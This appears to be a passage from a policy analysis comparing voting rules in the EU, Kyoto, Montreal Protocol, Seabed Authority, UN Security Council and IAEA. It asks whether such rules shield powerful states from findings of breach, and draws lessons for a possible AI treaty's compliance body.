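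A US diplomatic cable that Scoop published lists the states that supported the Commission on 25 November. Denmark, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Austria, the Netherlands, Finland and Greece voted to find that neither country had taken effective action. Denmark and Sweden could not vote on the notices because they did not use the euro. With the treaty's weights, the result for France was:

| | Finding of no effective action | Notice to France |
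|---|---|---|
| States entitled to vote | 14 | 11 |
| Their total votes | 77 | 60 |
| Votes needed | 52 | 40 |
| Votes in favour | 37 | 30 |
| Votes in favour if Germany had joined them | 47 | 40 |

The figures for Germany are the same, except that France's ten votes replace Germany's. Italy, Portugal, Ireland and Luxembourg withheld their support on both questions. Britain could vote only on the finding, and it withheld its support too.

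Germany's ten votes would have been exactly enough to give France notice, and France's would have been enough to give Germany notice. Excluding the accused state had little effect because another accused state, with the same interest in the outcome, could still vote. But France and Germany also needed the support of Italy and several smaller governments, some of which may have agreed with them that budget cuts would harm a weak economy. If the treaty had excluded both accused states from both cases, the finding would still have failed, with 37 of the 45 votes it needed, and so would the notice, with 30 of the 34 it needed.

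The ministers instead adopted conclusions that put the procedures on hold. The night before, only Spain, Finland and Austria had backed Zalm's demand to keep fines possible, according to Expatica's *Dutch lose EU budget battle* (2003). If the Netherlands and those three states were the only euro members to oppose the conclusions, the conclusions on France had 40 of the 60 votes, exactly two-thirds, and Germany's vote was necessary for that result too. Belgium and Greece, which had voted for the Commission's measures, also backed the conclusions on France.

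The European Central Bank's Governing Council said it "deeply regrets" the outcome (*Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, 2003). RFE/RL (2003) reported that even some of the smaller states that had voted against the Commission admitted they might have set a dangerous precedent.

The Commission took the Council to court and partly won. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the judges annulled the conclusions that put the procedures on hold, because the Council had used a method that the treaty did not provide. But they declared the challenge to the Council's failure to act inadmissible. The court could thus stop the members from using a procedure outside the treaty, but it did not provide the majority that the Council had lacked. An AI treaty with a court would have the same gap unless the judges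 could find a state in breach themselves.

In February 2005, Greece became the first country to receive a notice. Under the Nice weights, which applied by then, Greece had 12 votes in the Council, while France and Germany had 29 each. The Council seems to have treated strong states more leniently than weak ones, though Greece had also admitted to reporting false deficit figures for years. Germany's protection was temporary, since the Council gave it notice in March 2006, after the members had loosened the budget rules.

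The present double majority would have protected France more than the old weights did. Among the same 11 voting euro members, the six that supported a notice had half of the weighted votes in 2003, but they have only 39% of the population on the 2026 figures. They would now need one more state and a total of 65% of the population. Adding Germany alone would meet both requirements. It has 32% of the 11 members' population, compared with 17% of their votes under the old weights, so its support would have been even more valuable to France.

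Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro member stands unless a qualified majority of states rejects it within ten days. The accused state's allies now need a qualified majority to stop a fine, when a blocking minority used to be enough. That makes large states much easier to fine, at least on paper, but the Council still has to vote for the earlier finding that a state failed to act.

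### Hungary: money and Article 7

Hungary is the clearest case of the present rule being used against a member. Since 2021 the EU has been able to withhold money from a state whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. The Commission proposes a measure, and the Council can adopt or change it by the ordinary double majority, with the accused state still voting.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending 65% of the funding for three programmes in Hungary, worth about €7.5 billion, over corruption and weak controls on public contracts. On 15 December the Council suspended 55%, about €6.3 billion. The Council found Hungary's remedies inadequate and imposed the sanction in the same decision.

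Hungary's own vote gave it almost no protection. Hungary has 2.11% of the EU's population, and even with Poland, then its closest ally, it would have had little more than 10%. To block the decision, the two would have needed states with another quarter of the population, or 11 more states of any size.

Hungary had more influence through votes that required unanimity. It had been blocking two such measures, an €18 billion EU loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. It dropped its objections during the December negotiations, when the other governments also agreed to the smaller suspension and approved Hungary's €5.8 billion plan for pandemic recovery money. Like the United States in the IMF, Hungary could trade a veto on one subject for concessions on another. For a small state facing a double majority, a veto elsewhere may provide more influence than any plausible change in its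 voting weight.

Comparing Hungary with France and Germany suggests that large members fare better, but the cases differ in too many ways to attribute this to the voting rule alone. Germany could vote on France in 2003, and a budget deficit in a recession is easier to excuse than corruption involving EU money. Hungary also had far fewer allies. A large state that had lost as much sympathy might also have lost the vote, although it would have needed fewer allies to block the decision.

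The EU had already tried to deal with Hungary through Article 7 of its main treaty, a procedure for states that breach the EU's basic values. The European Parliament opened the case in September 2018 by 448 votes to 197. Article 7 excludes the accused state from voting, but its thresholds are much higher at the stages where governments make a finding:

| Decision | Does Hungary vote? | Majority needed |
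|---|---|---|
| Suspending EU funds | Yes | 15 of 27 states, with 65% of the population |
| Finding a clear risk of a serious breach | No | 21 of 26 states |
| Finding a serious and persistent breach | No | No other state votes against |
| Suspending rights such as voting | No | 19 of 26 states, with 65% of their population |

At the IMF, heavier penalties are harder to pass. Under Article 7, by contrast, the second finding is harder to pass than the suspension of voting rights that follows it, because even one small ally can block the finding. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other while both faced Article 7 cases, as France and Germany had done in 2003. The Commission ended Poland's case in 2024 after a change of government there.

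At the start of 2026 the funds were still suspended, and Hungary had permanently lost more than €1 billion because it had run out of time to use the money. Under Article 7, ministers had questioned the Hungarian government at several hearings over more than seven years but had never voted on even the first finding.

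## What happens when a class of states must give its own majority?

Under a concurrent majority, a finding can fail despite overwhelming support if one class of states does not back it. The closest precedent for an AI treaty is the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose parties used such a rule to decide whether states were in breach.

### Kyoto's enforcement branch

The Protocol set emission targets only for industrialised countries, including the former communist states of Europe. These countries are called Annex I parties, after the list that names them in the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC). The enforcement branch, a ten-person body within the Protocol's Compliance Committee, was responsible for findings of breach and could make them only against Annex I parties. The class with its own majority was therefore also the class that could be found in breach, and the same would probably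 be true of capable states under an AI treaty.

The branch had to try for consensus first. If that failed, a decision needed the votes of three-quarters of the members voting, including a majority of those from Annex I parties and a majority of those from other parties, according to UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005). The branch had ten members: one from each of the UN's five regions, one from the small island states, two from Annex I parties and two from other parties. The seats for western and eastern Europe normally go to Annex I countries, so the usual split is four members from Annex I and six from the rest.

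If all ten vote, three-quarters means eight, so a finding can survive at most two no votes:

| No votes | Three-quarters reached? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Yes | Passes |
| Two, both from Annex I | Yes | Fails, because Annex I members are split 2–2 |
| Two, at least one from outside Annex I | Yes | Passes |
| Three or more | No | Fails |

Ten members can reach three-quarters in 56 ways, and requiring an Annex I majority blocks only six of them. Requiring a majority of the other six members never changes the result, because a three-quarters vote allows at most two no votes, which leaves at least four of the six in favour.

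On Coleman's measure, the Annex I test raises each Annex I member's power to prevent a decision from 64% to 72% and lowers each other member's to 60%. This modest advantage depends on how the members divide between the two classes. If the member for Asia came from Japan, which is an Annex I party, each class would have five members. Two no votes would then always leave a majority in both classes, so neither class test could change a result when everyone voted.

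Abstentions can make the class test matter more, because the rule counts only yes and no votes. Suppose three Annex I members abstain, the fourth votes no, and the other six vote yes. The finding gets 86% of the votes cast but fails, since the only Annex I vote was against it.

These calculations describe the voting rule. They don't show how governments would vote in blocs, because the members of the branch serve as individuals. Members must have legal experience, and the UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022) requires them to take an oath of impartiality and withdraw from any case in which they have a conflict of interest. The accused state can argue its case at a hearing, but its representatives must leave before the members decide. Governments still choose the members, and the conflict-of-interest rule does not mention nationality, so politics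 could enter through the elections.

Developing countries wanted a political check on the branch even though it could not accuse them. They won a right of appeal to the full meeting of the parties, which Climate Action Network (2021) described as a significant concession to developing countries. A state could appeal only against a decision about its emissions target, and only if it believed the branch had denied it due process. The decision stood during the appeal, and overriding it took three-quarters of the parties voting. A strong state would therefore have needed far more supporters to overturn a finding than to block one in the branch.

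### Twelve cases

UNFCCC lists twelve cases before the branch, involving eleven states:

| State | Period | Main issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 2008 | National system for estimating emissions | Barred from emissions trading for seven months |
| Canada | 2008 | Registry of emission units | Closed without a finding of breach |
| Croatia | 2009–12 | 3.5 million tonnes added to its baseline | Barred until after it dropped the claim |
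| Bulgaria | 2010–11 | National system | Barred, then readmitted |
| Romania | 2011–12 | National system | Barred, then readmitted |
| Ukraine | 2011–12 | National system | Barred, then readmitted |
| Lithuania | 2011–12 | National system | Barred, then readmitted |
| Slovakia | 2012–13 | National system and inventory | Found in breach, later cleared |
| Ukraine (again), Monaco, Kazakhstan | Later | In Kazakhstan's case, reporting and its registry | Closed by September 2025 |
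| Liechtenstein | 2024–25 | Emission units not retired in time | Found in breach, then cleared |

Most of the cases were about how a state measured or recorded its emissions. On 17 April 2008, the branch found that Greece had not shown it could maintain the institutions and skilled staff its national system needed. It readmitted Greece to emissions trading that November, after Greece had submitted revised reports and plans, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Romania waited longer, from August 2011 to July 2012 (Climate Litigation Database, *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol*). Canada avoided a finding by getting its registry working before the branch ruled.

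Croatia resisted the most. It had added 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to its baseline, which would have loosened its target, and an expert review team rejected the addition. Croatia appealed against the branch's decision. It later stopped disputing the experts' finding and asked to be readmitted, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*.

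Liechtenstein's case did concern an emissions target, but the problem was mostly administrative. The country had missed the deadline to retire (formally use up) about 1.56 million emission units to cover its emissions. The branch confirmed the breach in February 2025 and closed the case that September, once Liechtenstein had retired the units under a special arrangement and trained its staff. UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025) records that all ten members took part and adopted this closing decision by consensus.

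One consensus decision is weak evidence of how the branch adopted its earlier findings. But every finding needed either consensus or a majority of the Annex I members. Seven of the first eight cases ended in a finding of breach, so in those seven the Annex I members must have gone along with a finding against a state of their own class.

The procedure was also reasonably quick. According to the UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, an ordinary case was supposed to take about 35 weeks, and cases about eligibility for trading had shorter deadlines. Expert review teams could bring a case without any government making an accusation. The penalty also mattered, because a state barred from trading emission units could not sell its surplus. Several eastern European states had large surpluses, which gave them a good reason to fix their reporting.

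However, the branch never had to judge a major power that had clearly missed its target. The United States did not ratify the Protocol. China and India had no binding targets, so the branch had no authority to make a finding against them. Canada's emissions were well above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw. It left a year later, before anyone could formally assess its emissions for 2008–12, so it did not need a class majority to protect it. Huggins (2015) notes in *The Desirability of Depoliticization* that the system's failure to deal with Canada drew heavy criticism.

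The penalty for exceeding a target was also easy to escape. The branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from a state's next allowance for every excess tonne, but a state that took no target for the next period had no allowance to deduct from. The parties never agreed on a third period. After the Liechtenstein case, the Committee saw no need to schedule more meetings and asked the parties to consider its future, according to UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025).

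Huggins gives another reason to be cautious about the record. The expert review teams did much of the work of getting states to comply, partly through informal diplomacy, and she questions how consistent these small teams were. If they settled many problems before the branch saw them, its twelve cases are not a fair sample of all breaches. An AI treaty would have the same problem if inspectors negotiated quietly with powerful states and reported only weaker ones.

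### The Seabed Authority's chambers

The International Seabed Authority gives several classes of states their own say. The Authority's members elect a Council of 36 from five groups, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Group A consists of major consumers or importers of the minerals, group B of the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and group C of major exporters of the same minerals mined on land. Group D represents developing countries with special interests, and group E gives every region a fair share of the seats.

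These groups form four voting chambers under a 1994 agreement that revised the seabed rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Groups A, B and C are each a chamber of four members, and the developing countries in groups D and E together form a much larger one. When consensus fails, most decisions on matters of substance need the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any chamber can block a decision by opposing it.

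If all 36 members vote, a proposal needs 24 votes, so it normally takes 13 members to defeat it. But three of the four investors can defeat it even if the other 33 members support it. This is a much larger privilege than Annex I members had under Kyoto, where two members of the class could defeat a proposal, which otherwise took three.

The protection depends heavily on a state's chamber. An accused state in the investors' chamber would need two of the other three investors to join it in opposing a decision. A small developing country would need most of the developing countries on the Council to do so. States with large seabed investments are therefore the easiest to shield, and are also among the most likely to be in a dispute about mining.

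Under the Convention, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, rather than the Council, decides whether a member state has committed gross and persistent violations. The Assembly of all members can suspend the state's rights only after the Chamber finds such violations and the Council recommends suspension. The Council's own chambers can still block that recommendation, but they have no vote on the finding. An AI treaty could likewise leave findings of breach to a tribunal and reserve any class-majority requirement for votes on sanctions.

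### A reserved seat for the United States

The United States refused to sign the Convention in 1982. The Reagan administration had several objections to its seabed rules, including that the voting system did not adequately protect American interests. The 1994 agreement was meant to overcome objections of this kind from industrialised countries. Besides creating the chambers, it gave the right to a seat among the consumers to the country that had the world's largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States.

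The Clinton administration found the chambers good enough and signed the agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never consented, which requires a two-thirds vote. The chambers did not win over enough senators, some of whom objected to paying royalties to an international body or to giving it authority over American companies. Forethought's explanation that the Authority lost the United States by refusing weighted votes is therefore incomplete.

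This is a serious problem for the argument that giving capable states a larger say will bring them into an AI treaty. A concession on voting can satisfy the diplomats who negotiate a treaty and still not win over a legislature that dislikes the treaty for other reasons. The states that did join remain bound by the concession. The investors, consumers and exporters on the Council can still block decisions more than thirty years later, although the state whose objections did so much to produce the rule never joined.

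### The inquiry into seabed contractors

The Authority is now dealing with a possible breach that heavily involves the United States, which is not a member. In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under a US law of 1980. Two other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, hold exploration contracts with the Authority, and the American applications cover many of the same areas, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Nauru and Tonga sponsor these contracts and are responsible for supervising the companies.

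The Council launched an inquiry in July 2025, as reported in RNZ's *International Seabed Authority launches inquiry into deep sea mining firm* (2025). In January 2026, the Secretary-General asked all 21 contractors whether anything had put them at risk of breaking their contracts. All answered no. Two also called the inquiry unlawful, arguing that the Secretary-General had no power to investigate them and that an expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, already had a process for monitoring contractors.

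The Commission rejected this argument in the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026). It pointed out that the standard contract lets the Secretary-General demand further information, and that the Convention makes the Council responsible for supervising activities on the seabed. It also argued more broadly that mining regimes set up by single states threaten the whole system and raise new legal questions. That may be true, but it is a weaker basis for accusing a company than a specific clause in its contract.

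The Commission picked out two contractors for closer attention without naming them. In March the Council supported a continued inquiry, but the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the report* (2026) states that this is "a preliminary step and does not constitute a finding of non-compliance". The two contractors received three questions and had until 31 May to reply.

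No answers came. In June, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining took the Authority to the Tribunal, arguing that the inquiry had been unfair. On 29 June the president of the Seabed Disputes Chamber told both sides not to do anything that would hinder an order she or the Chamber might make, and the Commission concluded on legal advice that it could not continue for the time being, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026).

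The judges ordered provisional measures on 18 July. Six days later, the Council reaffirmed the importance of the inquiry and told the Commission to explain its procedures and questions to the contractors. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) gives the contractors until the end of the Council's next session, in 2027, to respond. The Council therefore can't expect full answers until the inquiry has run for about two years.

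At the same July meeting, the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and the Council stated that the extension did not limit any later action. Greenpeace warned that a failure to impose consequences could look like permission to mine outside the system. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes no vote on the extension or on the decision about the inquiry, which members negotiated behind closed doors.

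The case therefore provides almost no evidence about how the chambers would vote on a finding. So far, the delays have come from unanswered questions, a lawsuit and doubts about the procedure. But it does show how little the Authority can do about a non-member state. The Authority can question the contractors and press Nauru and Tonga to supervise them, but the United States can issue permits whatever the Council decides.

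American officials have continued with the applications. The US ocean agency NOAA certified one for exploration, and conservation groups challenged this in court in September, alleging that NOAA had withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). By October the areas claimed under American law rivalled the Authority's licences in size, according to the title of The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December.

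An AI developer could do much the same. If its home government had joined a treaty that limited large training runs, the company could set up a subsidiary in a country that had not joined and train its model there. The treaty body could then question only the parent company and its home state, and no voting rule would give it authority over the government that allowed the training.

### The Montreal Protocol's two groups

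In the early 1990s, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer replaced the consumption-weighted vote that O'Neill and Peleg described with a rule requiring class majorities. The new rule requires two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries that qualify for easier terms and a majority of all the other parties. This fixed a problem with the old rule, which gave countries that used few of the chemicals little weight in deciding how fast everyone should give them up.

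Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the Protocol's nearly 200 parties, so they could reach two-thirds without a single vote from the developed ones. The class majority prevents this. About 25 developed countries can now block a change, when it would otherwise take about 67 parties. The next table compares this with the other two treaties, assuming that everyone votes:

| Class | No votes that block if all come from the class | No votes needed without the class rule |
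|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 4 Annex I members | 2 | 3 |
| Kyoto, 6 other members | 3 | 3 |
| Seabed Council, a chamber of 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Montreal, about 50 developed countries | about 25 | about 67 |

A class majority matters most when the class is small and the general threshold is fairly low. If the treaty requires a very large general majority, as Kyoto did, the class majority adds little protection because a few opponents can already block a finding. Drafters negotiating a treaty with a high general threshold could therefore offer capable states a class majority while making findings against them only slightly harder. But the high threshold would also make findings against all other states harder.

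The Montreal parties use this rule to adjust the targets and, if consensus fails, to decide on the fund that helps developing countries meet them. The rule does not apply to findings of breach. A committee of ten parties examines possible breaches and makes recommendations to the full meeting. The Montreal Protocol is thus a precedent for giving rich and poor countries, as groups, a veto over new obligations but not over decisions on whether a state has met existing ones.

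### Approval or objection

Kyoto required each class to approve a finding, whereas the Seabed Authority lets a majority of a chamber block a decision by objecting. Forethought summarises the Seabed Council's rule as two-thirds and a majority of each chamber, which would instead require each chamber's approval. The difference matters when a class is evenly divided. If two of four members vote yes and two vote no, the tie blocks the decision under a rule requiring approval, but not under a rule requiring a majority to object.

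Abstentions widen the gap. The result also depends on whether "majority" means a majority of those who vote or of everyone in the class. For a class of four, assuming that the decision has enough votes overall:

| Yes–no–abstain in the class | Majority of voters must approve | Majority of the whole class must approve | Majority of voters may object | Majority of the whole class may object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
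| 2–2–0 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 2–0–2 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 1–1–2 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0–1–3 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0–0–4 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The second column shows Kyoto's rule. The protocol's text does not cover the case where every member of a class abstains, but the natural reading is that the class has not given the required majority.

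Governments often abstain when they want neither to condemn an accused ally nor to defend it openly, as eleven members of the IAEA Board did over Iran in 2025. Under an approval rule, capable states could protect one another by abstaining, without voting no. Under an objection rule, they would have to vote against the finding, and explain why if the inspectors' evidence was strong. The UN Security Council has made a similar shift in practice, since a permanent member that abstains no longer blocks a resolution.

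An objection rule is therefore better if the drafters want to give capable states a safeguard without making it easy for them to stop a case. Blocking a finding should require objections from a majority of the whole class, because otherwise one state could block it while the rest abstained. The capable states would have reason to prefer an approval rule. They could argue that a finding against a major power is too dangerous to make without its peers' active support, and that an abstention should not count as support.

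The effect of requiring class majorities also depends on what the classes are asked to approve. When the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a mining plan, the Seabed Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days. The chamber requirement therefore helps the applicant, because a single chamber can block a rejection.

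Drafters of an AI treaty could reverse this by letting an expert panel's finding of breach stand unless two-thirds of the members voted to reject it, including a majority of the capable states and a majority of the rest. The capable states would still have a formal role, but the finding would stand if they refused to vote. Because an accused state would need to win over both groups to escape a finding, the most powerful states might well refuse to join on these terms.

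## Have such rules protected strong states from findings?

Critics of voting rules that favour powerful states object that these rules would fail in the cases that matter most. Under an AI treaty, only a state with a great deal of computing power could commit the most serious breach, such as secretly training a system far above the limit. A finding that requires the consent of that state or its allies will probably fail, while a finding against a country with one modest data centre would still pass. After some years the treaty body would have a long record of breaches by weak states, and strong states would appear to have kept their promises.

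How far such rules protect strong states depends on how much consent they require. The IMF can find the United States in breach without American votes, and under Kyoto the industrialised members accepted findings against other industrialised states. In the EU, France and Germany escaped in 2003 only because several other governments helped them. The protection is strongest when one state can block a finding against itself, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can.

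A voting rule can shield a state by letting it defeat a finding that most members support. It can also deter accusers from calling a vote they expect to lose. A count of defeated findings therefore understates the protection, as it does at the IMF. But accusers sometimes call a vote they know they will lose, to make the accused state defend itself in public.

### Two vetoes

The Security Council has five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and ten that the UN General Assembly elects for two years. A substantive decision needs nine yes votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting no, though not by abstaining. The Council can declare that a state has broken the UN Charter, though it is not a treaty's compliance body.

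In June 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. A draft resolution of 28 October called for "full and immediate compliance", according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*. Eleven members voted for it, France, Britain and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed it. Six days later the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, made the same call in *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), but it could only recommend compliance.

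The judges had already made a finding, and no government could vote on it, so this veto only stopped the Council from putting its authority behind the judgment.

Russia's veto of 25 February 2022, the day after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, came closer to blocking a finding. Albania and the United States had submitted a draft deploring Russia's aggression as a violation of the Charter. Eleven members supported it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*.

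The sponsors had already weakened the text to attract more votes. They removed a formal determination that Russia had committed acts of aggression and a reference to the part of the Charter that allows military enforcement, and they changed "condemns" to "deplores", according to Arab News' *Russia vetoes UN demand that Russia stop attacking Ukraine*. The eleven votes therefore overstate support for an outright finding.

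Both drafts had two more votes than they needed, and the accused state cast the only vote against each. Both would have passed if that state had been excluded from voting. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but members have rarely applied that rule, and it does not cover enforcement.

### Votes that nobody called

The Council's handling of Syria in 2011 is a clear example of how the threat of a veto can deter action. Crail reports in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* that France, Germany, Portugal and Britain circulated a draft condemning the Syrian government's human rights abuses, then withdrew it because Russia and China threatened to veto it. Syria had no seat on the Council, but its friends Russia and China protected it without having to cast a veto.

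Russia's veto kept the Security Council from acting on Ukraine for three years, although the General Assembly repeatedly supported Ukraine's territorial integrity, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *UN Security Council adopts neutral US stance on war in Ukraine* (2025). In February 2025 the Council adopted a short resolution that mourned the dead and called for a swift end to the war. It passed by ten votes to none, with France, Britain, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia abstaining, the United Nations (2025) reported. European members proposed three amendments and Russia two, but all five either lacked the votes or were vetoed, according to the United Nations' *UN / UKRAINE*.

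The United States wrote the neutral text itself, after President Trump had changed American policy on the war, so Russia's veto alone does not explain the wording. The United States had sponsored the accusation in 2022 but no longer wanted to make it, and no voting rule can correct for such a change.

### How much power a veto gives

A Council decision needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones, if we treat a permanent member's abstention as a no. Of the 32,768 ways in which 15 members can vote yes or no, 848 meet that test. The standard measures then give these results:

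| | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Power to prevent | 100% | 9.9% |
| Power to initiate | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Divisions in which a finding against it passes | None | 2.3% |

The last row assumes that the accused state votes no. A permanent member has ten times an elected member's power on the Banzhaf index, which is the more relevant measure for findings of breach, and about a hundred times on the Shapley-Shubik index. Permanent members have little power to initiate, because any of the other four can veto a proposal. A veto therefore protects its holder well but helps it little in getting another state condemned.

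*Equitable representation in councils* (Gould and Rablen, 2016) measures the UN Security Council against Penrose's standard of equal influence for every citizen, accounting for abstentions and how often each country sits on the Council. Britain has more than 21 times its equitable share of power, while China, with far more people, has about 3.8 times its share. Dominica, one of the smallest UN members, has 0.8% of its share. By region, Africa has about a third of its equitable share and Eastern Europe about double.

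These figures are useful in arguments about who deserves a seat, but they do not measure how well a state is protected from findings. Britain and China can each block any finding against themselves, even though Britain's excess on this standard is more than five times China's.

### Seats for advanced states, but equal votes

The IAEA's Board of Governors gives technologically advanced states a different kind of privilege. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member in any of eight world regions that the ten do not cover. In practice, it designates 13 members. The General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms, and those states cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. Designations last one year, but the Board can renew them indefinitely.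 The Board makes a finding by a majority of those present and voting.

The reserved seats were controversial from the beginning. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the argument through the agency's archives. The American draft of 1955 reserved ten of 16 seats for suppliers of technical assistance and nuclear material. Burma warned of a "monopoly", and Denmark warned that the draft would divide nations into groups "of unequal status". India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a "colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then a leading producer of uranium, replied that the agency could not exist without the producers, who therefore had a right to be represented.

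Egypt objected on more practical grounds that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. An AI treaty would face the same demand. The 1956 compromise provided for 23 seats, most of them for states other than the top suppliers, and delegates at the founding conference were reluctant to reopen it.

The critics did not have to overcome a weighted vote or a veto. An advanced state gets a near-permanent seat, and it can propose resolutions and lobby the other members, but Burkina Faso's vote counts as much as China's.

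### Recounting three findings

The Board's votes can be used to test what a concurrent majority would have done. The three findings below concern Iran in September 2005, Syria in June 2011 and Iran again in June 2025. Governments vote behind closed doors, and the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) attributes the 2005 list of votes to leaks.

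The votes come from IAEA (2005), Arms Control Wonk's *A Bridge Too Far?* (2011) and *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025). The IAEA's *Election of members to the Board of Governors* (2004) lists the designated members for the 2005 vote, and its notices of 2010 and 2024 list them for the other two votes. Seven nuclear-armed states sat on the Board each time: India, Pakistan and the five permanent members of the Security Council.

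| Yes–no–abstain | Iran, 2005 | Syria, 2011 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Board | 22–1–12 | 17–6–11 | 19–3–11 |
| Designated members | 9–0–4 | 8–2–3 | 8–2–3 |
| Nuclear-armed members | 4–0–3 | 3–3–1 | 3–2–2 |

All three findings passed under the Board's actual rule. If they had also needed the support of a class, the result would have depended on the class and on how the rule treated abstentions. The last row applies the Security Council's veto for comparison:

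| Extra requirement | Iran, 2005 | Syria, 2011 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of designated members who vote yes or no | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Majority of all 13 designated members | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Majority of nuclear-armed members who vote yes or no | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Majority of all seven nuclear-armed members | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| No permanent member of the Security Council votes no | Passes | Fails | Fails |

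Requiring a majority of the designated members would not have changed any of the three results. Requiring a majority of the nuclear-armed members would have defeated the Syrian finding whether or not abstentions counted as refusals, and the 2025 finding on Iran only if they did. Under an objection rule, where a class blocks a finding only if most of its members vote no, all three findings would have passed with either class.

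The choice of states matters as much as the rule. If the nuclear class had consisted only of the five permanent members, a majority would have supported every finding, by three votes to none in 2005 and three to two in the other cases. Adding India and Pakistan brings support within the class below a majority. But giving each of the five permanent members a veto defeats two findings out of three.

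### Why the votes might have been different

Governments cast these votes knowing the rule, and they would probably have behaved differently under another one. India's yes in 2005 surprised observers, who linked it to India's new relationship with the United States, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat*. India's was one of four yes votes from the seven nuclear-armed states taking part, so if it had abstained, the finding would have lacked a majority of them. Under a rule requiring that majority, Washington and Iran's friends would have lobbied India harder, and India could have asked for more in return.

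The resolution that found Syria in breach for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007, also referred the case to the Security Council. Mark Hibbs, who followed the meeting for Arms Control Wonk, wrote that the sponsors reportedly had a simple majority by the Monday of the week of the Board's vote, and that they left the draft more or less unchanged. According to one explanation he heard, the United States considered making the finding without an immediate referral, but dropped the idea when only one abstaining country was prepared to switch to yes. If that country was India, its vote would have produced a majority of the nuclear-armed members, four to three.

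Some abstainers also doubted the case itself. Diplomats told Crail that the legal basis was "fragile", because the agency's Director General had called the building only "very likely" a reactor and had relied partly on other countries' intelligence. These abstainers objected to the referral at least as much as to the finding, so the recount probably exaggerates opposition to a finding alone. Still, only 17 of the Board's 35 members supported the resolution. It would have failed by one vote under a rule requiring a majority of the whole Board, even if no special class of members had been given extra voting power.

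Russia and China could vote no in 2011 and 2025 without having to answer for the result, because their votes did not block the findings. If a no vote had defeated a finding, they might have abstained to avoid that responsibility, as they did in 2005. They might equally have been more willing to vote no because it would have worked. We cannot tell from the recount which they would have done.

A larger limit of this test is that Iran and Syria were both outside the designated class. In 2025 the eight designated members that supported the finding were the United States and its allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. Requiring a majority of the designated members looks harmless in the recount largely because most of them sided with the accusers. If one of the eight supporters were accused and the other seven voted against the finding, it would fail under that requirement.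 Seven no votes from the class would be enough to block it, compared with 18 on the whole Board if everyone voted.

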